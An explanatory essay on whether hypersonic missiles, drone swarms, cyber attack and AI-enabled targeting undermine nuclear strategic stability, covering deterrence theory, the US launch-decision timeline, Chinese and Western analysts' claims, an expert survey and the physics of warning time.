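# Hypersonic Weapons, AI and Decision Time: Why Fast Non-Nuclear Weapons Are Considered Destabilising

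## What is strategic stability, and how could non-nuclear weapons upset it?

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, as the United States and the Soviet Union built their first long-range missiles, and applied it mainly to nuclear weapons. But newer non-nuclear weapons might also damage, blunt or disable a rival's nuclear forces. These include hypersonic missiles, drone swarms, cyber and electronic attack, missile defence and anti-submarine systems. Many Chinese and Western analysts argue that these weapons, especially when artificial intelligence (AI) improves them, make nuclear war more likely, because leaders would have less time to decide and more reason to fear for their own forces.

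Scholars define strategic stability differently. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) says it exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (Chyba, 2020) uses a wider definition. It includes crisis stability, which also requires that peace survive false information, misreadings and breakdowns of command, and arms-race stability, which means that rivals have good reason to avoid rounds of building and counter-building. The wider definition suits this subject better because a leader who loses five minutes of thinking time gains no new reason to attack but may well make a worse mistake.

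### Why a second strike removes the reason to attack first

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an enemy's first attack. Wohlstetter (1958) argued this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, when most Western commentators believed that if both sides had the bomb, neither would dare to use it. One journalist had written that a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads would still be mad to attack a United States with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would almost certainly never take off. Even at ten separate sites, inside very strong shelters, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it was about one in a million.

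Wohlstetter lists six requirements for a retaliatory force, and survival is one of them. The force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there and destroy its targets. Because it must do all six, an enemy can look for the one it does least well.

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. Wohlstetter compared two sides that could each carry out such an attack successfully to gunfighters in a Western duel, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of staying alive.

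Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents' fear of each other could build until they fought. The version in Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks this, and either may shoot first to avoid being shot.

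Schelling (1980) turned the story into a small game. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack is worth *h*, suffering one costs *h*, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. Each side also has some probability *P* of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, error or a real preference for war. A rational player holds fire as long as *P* stays below 1 − *h*. With *h* at 0.5, a 20 per cent chance of an irrational attack on each side leaves both at peace, and an 80 per cent chance makes both attack at once. Surprisingly, fear of the other side's fear does not create a spiral, because both players can see whether the original danger is enough to justify attacking.

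According to the formula, counterforce weapons are destabilising because they increase the gain from a surprise attack, and the greater the gain, the less suspicion it takes to set one off. When *h* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the limit on *P* falls from one in two to one in ten. A secure second strike reduces this danger, since an attacker who will suffer retaliation regardless gains little by going first.

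Schelling found that the spiral can return if the two sides are simply nervous, or if their warning systems are fallible. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a seagull for a bomber, and tuning it to miss fewer attacks means accepting more false alarms. A side that feels in greater danger will usually tune it that way, which makes that side more likely to retaliate against an attack that never happened. Its rival is then in greater danger and has reason to do the same. Both end up worse off than if they had agreed to be less jumpy, but such an agreement is hard to police because a system's sensitivity depends partly on how long each side will wait to be sure an attack is real.

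Forces that can survive an attack ease both problems, because they remove most of the temptation to strike first and reduce the need to react quickly to what may be a false alarm. How hard they are to destroy depends partly on numbers, and small arsenals are much the easiest to disarm. Schelling imagined a defender who needs 100 missiles left over for retaliation, and an attacker whose missiles each have an even chance of destroying one of the defender's. The attacker must fire slightly more than 200 missiles if the defender starts with 200, more than 800 if the defender starts with 400, and more than 2,400 if the defender starts with 800.

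Wohlstetter warned that alertness, dispersal and mobility help forces survive but also raise the risk of accidental war, and that a shorter time for decision raises it further. The theory assumes two players, but Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, points out that there are now nine nuclear powers. Schelling had already noted that a state with a third party to fear has less reason to relax its alert.

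### A nuclear alert, minute by minute

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US documents, the option entered American war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It is attractive because missiles in fixed silos cannot be moved out of an attack's path, but it requires leaders to decide whether to launch before the incoming weapons arrive.

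An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how the United States would use that time during an alert.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Russia launches its missiles |
| 1 | A US infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
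| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers to a conference |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves their identity with a code |
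| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | US silo missiles launch |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The president has seven of the thirty minutes to decide, after a briefing of about one minute on the options and their consequences. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time during exercises and real alerts, and that those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that the president would have "at best 2-3 minutes" to weigh the options. Blair's table implies a similar figure if the president waits for the radars, which may not confirm the attack until minute 15. The president needs no one else's approval to order a launch, and nobody can recall the missiles afterwards.

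The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, studied the same problem at the request of Congress and was less alarmed. Its report, *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), argues that the decision process does not lead inevitably to a launch. A president can always decline to fire, and US policy is not to rely on launch on warning. Two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles must agree before officers treat an attack as real. False alarms in 1979 and 1980, one from a test scenario loaded by mistake and the other from a faulty computer chip, never got as far as a presidential decision. Chambers and colleagues worry more about a president who misreads a real but confusing war than about one who responds to a false alarm.

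They also observe that the pressure falls almost entirely on the silo missiles, because submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off given enough warning. Blair's timeline supports this. US submarines begin firing at minute 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and bombers strike 8 to 12 hours after the Russian launch. The deadline at minute 17 applies only to a president who is unwilling to lose the silos, or who fears that the attack will also destroy the means of giving orders.

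### Three clocks

Much of the debate about fast weapons fails to distinguish three lengths of time. Warning time is the time between detecting an attack and its arrival. Deliberation time is the part of warning time left for leaders after subtracting the time needed for detection, assessment and sending orders. The attack cycle is the time an attacker needs to find a target, decide to strike, fire and hit it.

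Blair's figures show how warning time and deliberation time relate. The satellite detects the attack at minute 1 and the earliest explosions occur at minute 27, which gives 26 minutes of warning. Assessing the attack and briefing the president take 9 of those minutes, and sending the order and launching the missiles take 10, which leaves 7 for deliberation. If an attack arrived 7 minutes sooner and every other step took as long as before, the loss of roughly a quarter of the warning time would leave no time to deliberate. Deliberation time can also shrink while warning time stays the same, for instance if jammed or contradictory sensor data slow the assessment.

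Speed also does not determine how much warning a defender gets. Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection for their whole flight, so they could give no warning even though they may be far slower than ballistic warheads.

A shorter attack cycle can make a mobile missile launcher easier to destroy, even if its owner gets just as much warning. If a truck-mounted launcher changes its hiding place every half hour, an attacker who needs an hour to find it, decide, fire and hit will strike an empty patch of forest, but one who needs twenty minutes may destroy it.

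So giving the attacker more speed is different from giving the defender less warning. People confuse the two partly because a hypersonic missile might do both at once.

### Five kinds of weapon, and what AI adds

Strategic non-nuclear weapons carry no nuclear warheads but could damage, blunt or disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Most of the discussion concerns five kinds, and Wohlstetter's hurdles are a convenient way to sort them.

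Three non-nuclear technologies could make it harder for nuclear forces to survive. Hypersonic missiles fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Some are glide vehicles that a rocket releases at high altitude, and others are cruise missiles with their own engines. Drone swarms are groups of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another instead of being steered individually, and they might search for mobile launchers or attack them. Anti-submarine systems use sensors, ships, aircraft and underwater vehicles to find the submarines that states trust most to deliver a second strike.

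Cyber and electronic attacks threaten a state's ability to decide to retaliate and to communicate that decision. An attacker might break into, jam or deceive nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links and people that warn nuclear forces and send them orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the American system cites an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne parts, and some of these also serve non-nuclear forces. Missile defence acts after retaliatory missiles have been launched. A defence that would fail against a full-scale attack might still stop the few missiles that had survived a first strike.

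The Pentagon's 2024 report on nuclear employment strategy counts both nuclear attacks of any kind and a "significant, high-consequence non-nuclear attack" with strategic effects as strategic attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on Strategic Command.

Unlike the five items on this list, AI is what Chyba calls an enabling technology, which is not itself a weapon but changes what many weapons can do. An AI-augmented system uses machine learning for part of its work, such as sensing, guidance, coordination or planning. It might sort satellite images faster than human analysts can, or keep a swarm together when an enemy jams its radio links. Chyba also notes that military AI may advance in secret until someone uses it, whereas a state cannot develop a credible missile defence without tests that its rivals can watch. Rivals who cannot tell how capable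 a system is tend to plan for the worst.

### The argument in four premises

Put in order, the case that these weapons are destabilising runs as follows.

1. The weapons shorten warning time or deliberation time.
2. They can threaten nuclear forces or the command system that controls them.
3. States under such pressure adopt riskier postures or misjudge what is happening.
4. Nuclear use therefore becomes more likely.

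Premises 1 and 2 are independent, so a critic of the whole argument has to address both. Jamming an early-warning satellite would reduce the time a government has to decide without making any of its missiles easier to destroy. Quietly tracking its submarines for weeks would endanger its second strike but leave it just as much time to decide.

The premises do not carry equal weight, however. Lost time does most harm to a government that believes it must use its forces quickly or lose them, while a government confident that its submarines and communications would survive an attack can wait. Anyone who relies on premise 1 must therefore also show that something the government cares about is vulnerable, although ordinary nuclear missiles may create that vulnerability even without new weapons.

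Premise 3 covers two reactions. Governments can change their posture in advance. Trinkunas and Lin list the likely changes: launch on warning for newly vulnerable weapons, a lower threshold for nuclear use, more emphasis on destroying the enemy's nuclear forces first, and pre-delegation, which gives commanders authority to act without a new order from above. Leaders can also judge badly in the moment, because people in a hurry fall back on mental shortcuts. Both reactions are possible even if the new weapons don't work. Chyba expects that even an imperfect system for tracking mobile missiles would alarm the countries whose missiles it tracked.

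The step to premise 4 is not automatic, because it depends on how governments respond to danger. In Schelling's model of two calm players, extra danger has no effect until it crosses a limit, and then it changes the outcome completely. If two states instead keep adjusting fallible warning systems, each increase in danger can raise the risk a little further. Which model real governments resemble depends on their people and institutions, and can't be determined from a missile's performance figures.

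## What do Chinese and Western analysts claim, and where do they differ?

Both European and Chinese writers have drawn on James Johnson's version of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, expects AI to have little effect on its own. He sees it as a force multiplier that makes existing weapons faster, more accurate and better coordinated, and so adds to any harm they already do to stability. Better sensors, computers and communications were already speeding up war, and Johnson thinks this would probably have happened without AI.

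Johnson worries mainly about inadvertent escalation, in which one side's action provokes a step towards wider or nuclear war that it did not intend. Entanglement, the sharing of bases, sensors, missiles or communications by nuclear and non-nuclear forces, makes this more likely. For example, an attack on a radar that tracks aircraft may also leave officers unable to detect nuclear missiles. If both sides are also acting faster, they have less time to discover the mistake.

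Johnson accepts that experts disagree about whether many of these systems will work, but argues that a state's belief that its nuclear forces are at risk is enough to be destabilising. Engineering evidence alone therefore can't refute the argument, but Chinese analysts' views of American weapons are direct evidence for or against it.

### Johnson's case on swarms and hypersonic missiles

Johnson suggests that AI-augmented drone swarms could search for and track mobile missile launchers, help existing missiles reach their targets, jam or attack air defences and early-warning systems ahead of a larger strike, and hunt submarines from the surface or underwater. A weaker nuclear power that expected swarms to be used this way might feel it had to use its nuclear weapons or lose them.

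Submarine hunting is the most disputed of the four. Johnson reports doubts that it would work, because small drones may not carry sensors able to detect a deeply submerged submarine, their batteries limit their range, and the patrol areas are vast. Others reply that a swarm could wait at the narrow passages submarines use after leaving port. Johnson argues that the fear of such drones does not depend on who is right. China has few missile submarines, so American underwater drones programmed to follow only its conventionally armed submarines might still alarm Chinese commanders.

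The argument that hypersonic missiles are destabilising rests largely on the defender's uncertainty. If Chinese sensors detected one launched from the United States, Beijing might not know whether it was heading for China, because the missile can manoeuvre. Even if it was, Beijing could not tell what it would hit or whether its warhead was nuclear. Johnson calls these problems destination, target and warhead ambiguity, and expects a government facing all three to assume the worst. Better early warning might not help, because although it could make China more confident that its forces would survive, it would also give Chinese officers more time to watch a missile they could not identify.

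AI would mainly help the attacker. Software could plan a glide vehicle's route within minutes and correct it in flight if the target moved, which might let a missile hit a mobile launcher before the launcher relocates. Johnson cites the analyst James Acton's caution that the intelligence and command systems needed for such a strike lag behind the missiles.

Defenders lose deliberation time when they can't tell where a missile is heading or whether its warhead is nuclear. A slow missile would cause the same uncertainty if it could change course and carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Faster targeting has a different effect, which is to shorten the attack cycle.

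### What Chinese authors fear

Johnson writes that Chinese analysts "broadly concur" with Western analysts that hypersonic weapons are destabilising because they speed up war. Chinese writing supports only part of that claim.

In *Conventional Challenges to Strategic Stability* (2018), Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace draws on the Chinese literature about hypersonic technology. Zhao explains that Chinese strategists traditionally used "strategic stability" to describe the whole relationship between two countries, including its politics, diplomacy and economics. As they adopted Western nuclear theory, more of them used the term to mean mutual vulnerability, in which neither side can escape the other's retaliation. Chinese leaders attach the highest importance to keeping the United States vulnerable in this way. American investment in hypersonic weapons worries them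 because fast, accurate non-nuclear missiles might undermine that mutual vulnerability. Zhao emphasises this concern rather than the loss of decision time.

China's nuclear posture helps to explain why. Since 1964 it has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. A force that plans to absorb an attack and then retaliate needs missiles that survive, but gains little from five extra minutes of warning. That may be changing. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* noted in 2025 that the US Defense Department assesses that China is building sensors that would give it the option of launching on warning. Warning time will matter more to Beijing as it relies more on that option.

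*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Saalman, 2019) already gave more attention to time. It collects essays by 13 East Asian, Russian and American experts, following a workshop in Beijing. Its editor, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes "strategic time pressure", the idea that faster decisions on the battlefield compel military leaders to hand more command to machines. But many of the contributors also saw AI as an equaliser for weaker states. A country has good reason to want machines that can respond quickly if it fears a disarming first strike and doubts that its own people could react in time.

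Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, found the same tension in a bibliography of Chinese-language writing. Shorter decision time appears there as both an expected benefit of military AI, because Chinese forces could react faster, and a risk, because leaders with less time to decide could miscalculate.

### Officers, professors and sceptics

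Authors at Chinese military institutions mostly describe ways in which an enemy could disable China's nuclear forces. China Brief, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, gives several examples. Zhang Yan of the National Defense University wrote in 2018 that non-nuclear long-range precision weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology argued in 2021 that AI-enabled cyberattacks could paralyse nuclear systems so quickly that a government would struggle to work out who was responsible. They argued that this would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons, especially in a country that relied on launch on warning. An opinion article the same year in the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and leave one side with "unilaterally assured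 destruction", a play on "mutually assured destruction".

University scholars hold a wider range of views than military officers. Ding Yi, of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University, are as alarmed as the officers. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), an article on how American military AI affects stability between China and the United States, they argue that it could shift the balance between attack and defence in three ways. It would improve American nuclear weapons and the aircraft that carry them, make Chinese missile bases and submarines easier to find, and strengthen American missile defence. Washington would then have more reason to strike first.

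Liu and Li (2024) of Shanghai International Studies University give another reason for concern in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a study of AI in American military strategy. They expect AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and its use is hard to trace.

Others are hopeful. In a 2018 report published by a security centre at Tsinghua University, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other, and that a country could offset some of the danger by hardening its missile silos (cited in Saalman, 2026, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*). In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University expected AI to make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely.

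Some Chinese authors doubt the threat. China Brief describes a 2020 article in the Journal of International Studies that points out that conventionally armed drones are ineffective against reinforced silos, have less range than ballistic missiles, and would have to search oceans and mountain caves for the rest of China's force. Su and Yuan translate an author who accepts that AI can in theory improve surveillance, but denies that it will fundamentally change whether a major power's nuclear weapons survive or get through defences. If so, stability among the major powers would not essentially change.

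This answers the part of the argument about survival, but not the part about false alarms or confused leaders. Another author in the same bibliography replies that AI would be dangerous even if it only made retaliation less credible, without destroying the basis of deterrence, because leaders with very little time would then feel more pressure to strike first.

So "broadly concur" overstates the agreement, which also partly reflects Chinese analysts' use of Western sources. Su and Yuan quote two PLA analysts whose list of nuclear uses for AI follows an article that Johnson published in 2019. Another passage they translate, on how machine learning would undermine confidence in a second strike, closely resembles a sentence in Johnson's 2020 article. Ding and Jiang rely largely on American officials, journalists and scholars to describe what American forces can do. The agreement still supports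 Johnson's point about beliefs, since the fear matters wherever it came from. But it provides little independent evidence that the weapons would work as people fear.

### What the 90-second figure means

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published chief China correspondent Chris Buckley's review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), the studies show that Chinese military researchers worry AI would help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, a leading PLA research institution in Beijing, wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

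The figure is an estimate of how quickly the United States might become able to decide, not a measurement of anything American forces have done. It does not show how much warning China would get, because an American missile takes just as long to reach China whether the president chose to launch it in 90 seconds or in 20 minutes.

In Blair's timeline of a nuclear alert, about 19 minutes pass between the first satellite detection and the end of the launch order, which is within the range that the two researchers call traditional. Ground radars can confirm an attack only once the missiles are in mid-flight, and faster software cannot make that happen sooner. If the 90 seconds are meant to cover the same steps, the president would have to act on satellite evidence alone.

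But AI could also leave more time for deliberation by speeding up the attack assessment and the president's briefing. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* reported in 2025 that U.S. Air Force and Space Force officials hope AI will shorten decision cycles in nuclear command, with humans always making or at least supervising the decisions.

A quick decision helps an attacker most against mobile launchers, since a government planning a surprise strike on fixed silos can deliberate for weeks. This reading fits the other fears in the studies, and it means the number concerns the attack cycle and the survival of Chinese missiles.

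Ding and Jiang use a similar figure, writing that a team at Carnegie Mellon University, working closely with the US military, cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They cite a 2020 article in an American aviation magazine and give the figure while discussing the pace of the modern battlefield, just before turning to nuclear crises. Choosing targets faster on a battlefield does not show that anyone could decide on nuclear retaliation in 20 seconds.

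### Whom each side blames

Ding and Jiang hold the United States responsible, arguing that Washington uses AI to preserve its military dominance and that China is "forced" to respond. The responses they list are the DF-41 intercontinental missile, the DF-17 hypersonic missile, anti-submarine technology, drones, electronic warfare and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They do not ask whether better Chinese anti-submarine technology might make American leaders fear for their own second-strike capability.

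They also judge similar technology differently depending on who owns it. They argue that AI in American nuclear command could lead to misjudgement and escalation, because commanders under time pressure would trust the machines too much and defer to them. Yet when they recommend that China use AI to improve its warning and command systems, they expect it to give leaders more time to decide and to reduce mistakes. Both effects are possible, but they don't explain why AI would have one effect in the United States and the other in China.

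China is working on much the same military uses of AI as the United States. In a 2026 survey, Saalman finds AI in the guidance and manoeuvring of China's DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles, in its early-warning systems, and in its air, surface and underwater drones. Johnson found a large volume of Chinese research on using neural networks to control glide vehicles. Stanciuc says China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences.

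American officials, too, give a one-sided account. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw, an American official who told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that China had expanded its arsenal "deliberately, and without constraint" and might reach parity within four or five years. The quoted passage omits the American programmes that Chinese authors give as the reason for the expansion, including missile defence, which Washington is now enlarging under the Golden Dome plan.

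China and the United States interpret the same events differently. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed. Stanciuc treats China's 320 or so new silos, and its launch of a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026, as ways of protecting a smaller force. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, cites China's missile test in the Pacific that month as a sign of how uncertain China's motives remain. Schelling's arithmetic on small arsenals supports the Chinese concern, but it does not establish how many warheads would be enough, which is what worries the Americans.

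Western scholars spread the blame more evenly than either government. Johnson discusses American drones and hypersonic missiles as threats to China, and attributes much of the danger to competition among several nuclear powers. But Johnson also says that China and Russia are disregarding the risks of AI-enabled swarms, while quoting Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, on American restraint. Work said the United States would not let a machine decide to use lethal force, but might have to reconsider if a rival proved more willing to. Ding and Jiang similarly defend Chinese weapons as a response to what the other side has done or may do.

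Each government gains from calling the other's weapons destabilising, because the charge helps justify its own spending and any resulting limits would fall mainly on the rival. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, report in *Deterring or Spiralling?* that Beijing has consistently described arms control in these fields as an American attempt to prevent China's military rise. In several off-the-record meetings, they asked senior American officials which specific Chinese AI programmes were feeding their concern about stability, and none could name one. Ellison and colleagues find it plausible that Silicon Valley companies hoping to sell AI to the Pentagon have helped to inflate the threat.

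Funding can subtly shape scholarship. Ding and Jiang wrote their article for a project on AI in American nuclear weapons, supported by Shanghai's social science planning programme, so the project partly determined their focus on American faults. Chinese analysts who offer reassurance also have a motive, because a state weakens its deterrent by admitting that it is vulnerable. These motives do not make the fears insincere, but they do mean that a warning about a rival's weapons carries less weight than the same warning about one's own.

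### How widely do experts share the worry?

US and Chinese experts can agree on the danger without agreeing on who is to blame. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a US–China dialogue whose members warned that an AI system interfering with nuclear command could leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

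To measure opinion more broadly, Ellison and colleagues asked 25 specialists in strategic stability, deterrence and disarmament to score five technologies from 1 to 5 for their effect on stability. The specialists came from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. The table gives the share who chose 4 or 5 for a first strike on nuclear forces and for a "bolt from the blue", an attack without warning that aims at a quick defeat.

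| Technology | First strike on nuclear forces | Bolt from the blue |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic weapons | 68% | 56% |
| Space capabilities | 62% | 47% |
| AI | 24% | 19% |
| Cyber | 24% | 14% |
| Directed energy | 14% | 9% |

Hypersonic weapons ranked first in both columns. Ellison and colleagues attribute this to the weapons' speed, manoeuvrability and ability to evade missile defences, which reduce warning and weaken confidence in a second strike. Respondents rated AI and cyber much lower, probably because both support a physical attack rather than replace it. They associated these technologies more with disrupting command.

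The sample is too small to be strong evidence. If all 25 experts answered, 68 per cent is 17 people, and the figure would have moved by 12 points if three of them had answered differently. Some experts probably skipped questions, since 62 per cent of 25 is not a whole number. Deterrence specialists may also take such threats more seriously than other military analysts would. The percentages do not separate Chinese from Western respondents, so they cannot show whether the two groups agree.

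The survey's low score for AI is weak evidence against Johnson, who also expects AI to matter little on its own. The survey scored AI separately from four other technologies, while Johnson's claim is about the effects of building it into missiles, drones and sensors. An expert who gave hypersonic weapons a 5 may have been thinking of a missile that AI helps to aim.

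## How much warning do hypersonic weapons take away?

Ellison and colleagues attribute their experts' alarm about hypersonic weapons partly to reduced warning. How much warning a defender loses depends on which older weapon the hypersonic one replaces, and on whether the defender watches with satellites or only with ground radar.

### How the missiles fly

A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes at most. The warhead then coasts in a high arc, mostly above the atmosphere, until gravity brings it down. The hypersonic threshold, Mach 5, is about 1.5 kilometres per second at the heights where hypersonic weapons fly. A ballistic warhead with a range of 2,000 km reaches about 4 km per second, and an intercontinental one about 7, so both are hypersonic. Many states therefore already have hypersonic weapons in the strict sense (Montgomery and Yoshihara 2023, *Speeding Toward Instability?*).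 Unlike ballistic warheads, glide vehicles and hypersonic cruise missiles can turn midway, because they spend much of their flight inside the atmosphere.

A glide vehicle launches on the same kind of rocket as a ballistic missile. After the rocket falls away, the vehicle coasts above the atmosphere, re-enters, pulls out of its dive and glides tens of kilometres above the ground. It has no engine, so air resistance slows it all the way to the target.

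A hypersonic cruise missile has a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air passing through it at supersonic speed. Scramjets work only above about Mach 4, so a booster rocket has to bring the missile to that speed first. Scramjets that burn jet fuel stop producing useful thrust at Mach 7 or 8. The engine lets the missile hold its speed, but the fuel makes it heavier.

A ground radar cannot detect objects hidden by the curve of the Earth. An object at height *h* comes over the horizon at a distance of *d* ≈ √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. For a glider at a height of 40 km, that is √(2 × 6,371 × 40), or about 710 km. At 3 km per second, it would arrive about four minutes later. A ballistic missile fired from 2,000 km away climbs so steeply that a radar at the target could detect it about three minutes after launch.

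The table applies the same arithmetic to four missiles fired from 2,000 km away, using typical average speeds and heights.

| Missile | Average speed | Flight time | Distance when radar at the target sees it | Radar warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, on a high arc | 3 km/s | 11 min | 1,700 km | 8 min |
| Glide vehicle, at 40 km | 2.5 km/s | 13 min | 710 km | 5 min |
| Hypersonic cruise missile, at 20 km | 1.8 km/s | 18 min | 500 km | 5 min |
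| Subsonic cruise missile, at 50 m | 0.25 km/s | 133 min | 25 km | Under 2 min |

Subsonic missiles are the slowest but give the least radar warning because they fly lowest. An attacker who replaces them with hypersonic missiles saves about two hours of flight time, a great advantage against moving targets, but may give the defender more radar warning. Replacing a ballistic missile with a hypersonic glider lengthens the flight by about two minutes but cuts radar warning by about three.

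### What satellites can see

The United States and Russia have both had infrared warning satellites since the 1970s, so neither depends on ground radar alone. Long-range gliders need rockets as large as those that launch ballistic missiles, so a satellite should detect either launch equally quickly. If detection takes one minute, as in Blair's timeline of a nuclear alert, the warning time is 12 minutes for the glider in the table and 10 minutes for the ballistic missile.

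A country without such satellites would lose much more warning. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) cites reports that China was developing a satellite warning system with Russian help. Until that system works reliably, an American glider would reduce China's warning more than a Chinese glider would reduce America's.

Air-launched cruise missiles are harder to detect, because aircraft can release them from almost anywhere and their boosters are small. In a 2013 test of the X-51A, an American experimental missile, the booster burned for less than 30 seconds. The older American warning satellites scan the Earth once every 10 seconds, so they would observe such a burn only two or three times. They might still detect it, since they routinely detected Iraq's short-range Scud missiles in 1991. But the missile would then cruise at about 1.5 km per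 second, much slower than a long-range glider, so it would produce less heat.

In 2021 China tested a rocket that entered low orbit and then released a glider. Montgomery and Yoshihara describe this as a serious problem for early warning, because such a weapon can circle the globe before it descends. Satellites would still detect the launch, but the weapon's orbit would not reveal where it will come down.

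### Tracy and Wright's models

Cameron Tracy and David Wright calculated how a long-range glider would perform compared with a ballistic missile launched on the same rocket. They modelled the glider on the HTV-2, an experimental American vehicle. They set its lift-to-drag ratio, which determines how efficiently it glides, at 2.6, which Acton (2015) estimated in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons* from Pentagon test data. They gave both the glider and the missile a mass of 1,000 kg.

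The simulated glider began to glide 10 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from its starting point, at 6.1 km per second. Air resistance then slowed it steadily. A glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed over the next 6,000 km.

Tracy and Wright found that the glider would take 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States, while a ballistic missile on its usual high arc takes about 30. But a ballistic missile can also fly a lower, shorter path, called a depressed trajectory, and would then arrive slightly before the glider. With a lighter warhead of 500 kg, it could cover 8,500 km in about 21 minutes.

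Losing five minutes of warning would cut the president's deliberation in Blair's timeline from seven minutes to two, if every other step took as long as before. But ballistic missiles on depressed trajectories could already take away as much time, and so could missiles fired from submarines close to the coast.

The larger change may be in how officers confirm an attack. In Blair's timeline, ground radars confirm the satellite warning by minute 15, but a radar near the target would not detect a glider until about minute 21. To launch the silo missiles in time, a president would have to decide by about minute 12, on satellite evidence alone. Radars placed further forward would detect the glider earlier if its route passed near them.

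Satellite tracking could partly make up for this, since a glider gets very hot. American officials have argued that existing satellites cannot follow one. A Pentagon under secretary said in 2020 that hypersonic missiles are at least 20 times dimmer than the targets those satellites track. Tracy and Wright reply that a satellite can track a glider if it is bright enough for the sensor to detect, even if a rocket plume is much brighter. They calculate that a glider starting at 6 km per second would stay visible to the older satellites for its first 19 minutes of gliding, and to newer ones almost to the end. The estimate for the newer satellites is less certain because it rests on a 2004 study of what such a system might achieve.

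Breaking Defense (2021) reported the Pentagon's objections to the study and raised the question of whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, is a good guide to newer gliders. Tracy and Wright accept that a higher lift-to-drag ratio would improve speed and range. But even if their glider lost no speed after reaching 6.1 km per second, it would still need almost 14 minutes to glide 5,000 km. With the 10 minutes before the glide, an 8,100 km flight would take about 24 minutes. A better design launched in the same way would therefore save a couple of minutes at most, though it could turn more and fly further.

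Tracy and Wright trace the widespread belief that hypersonic missiles halve the warning time partly to Senate testimony in 2019. The head of US Strategic Command said that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and a hypersonic weapon could take half that, "depending on where it is launched from". But a ballistic missile launched from closer would also arrive sooner. Tracy and Wright argue that Pentagon officials chose such comparisons to win support for their programmes. This motive is harder to prove than the flight times, and Tracy worked at the time for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control.

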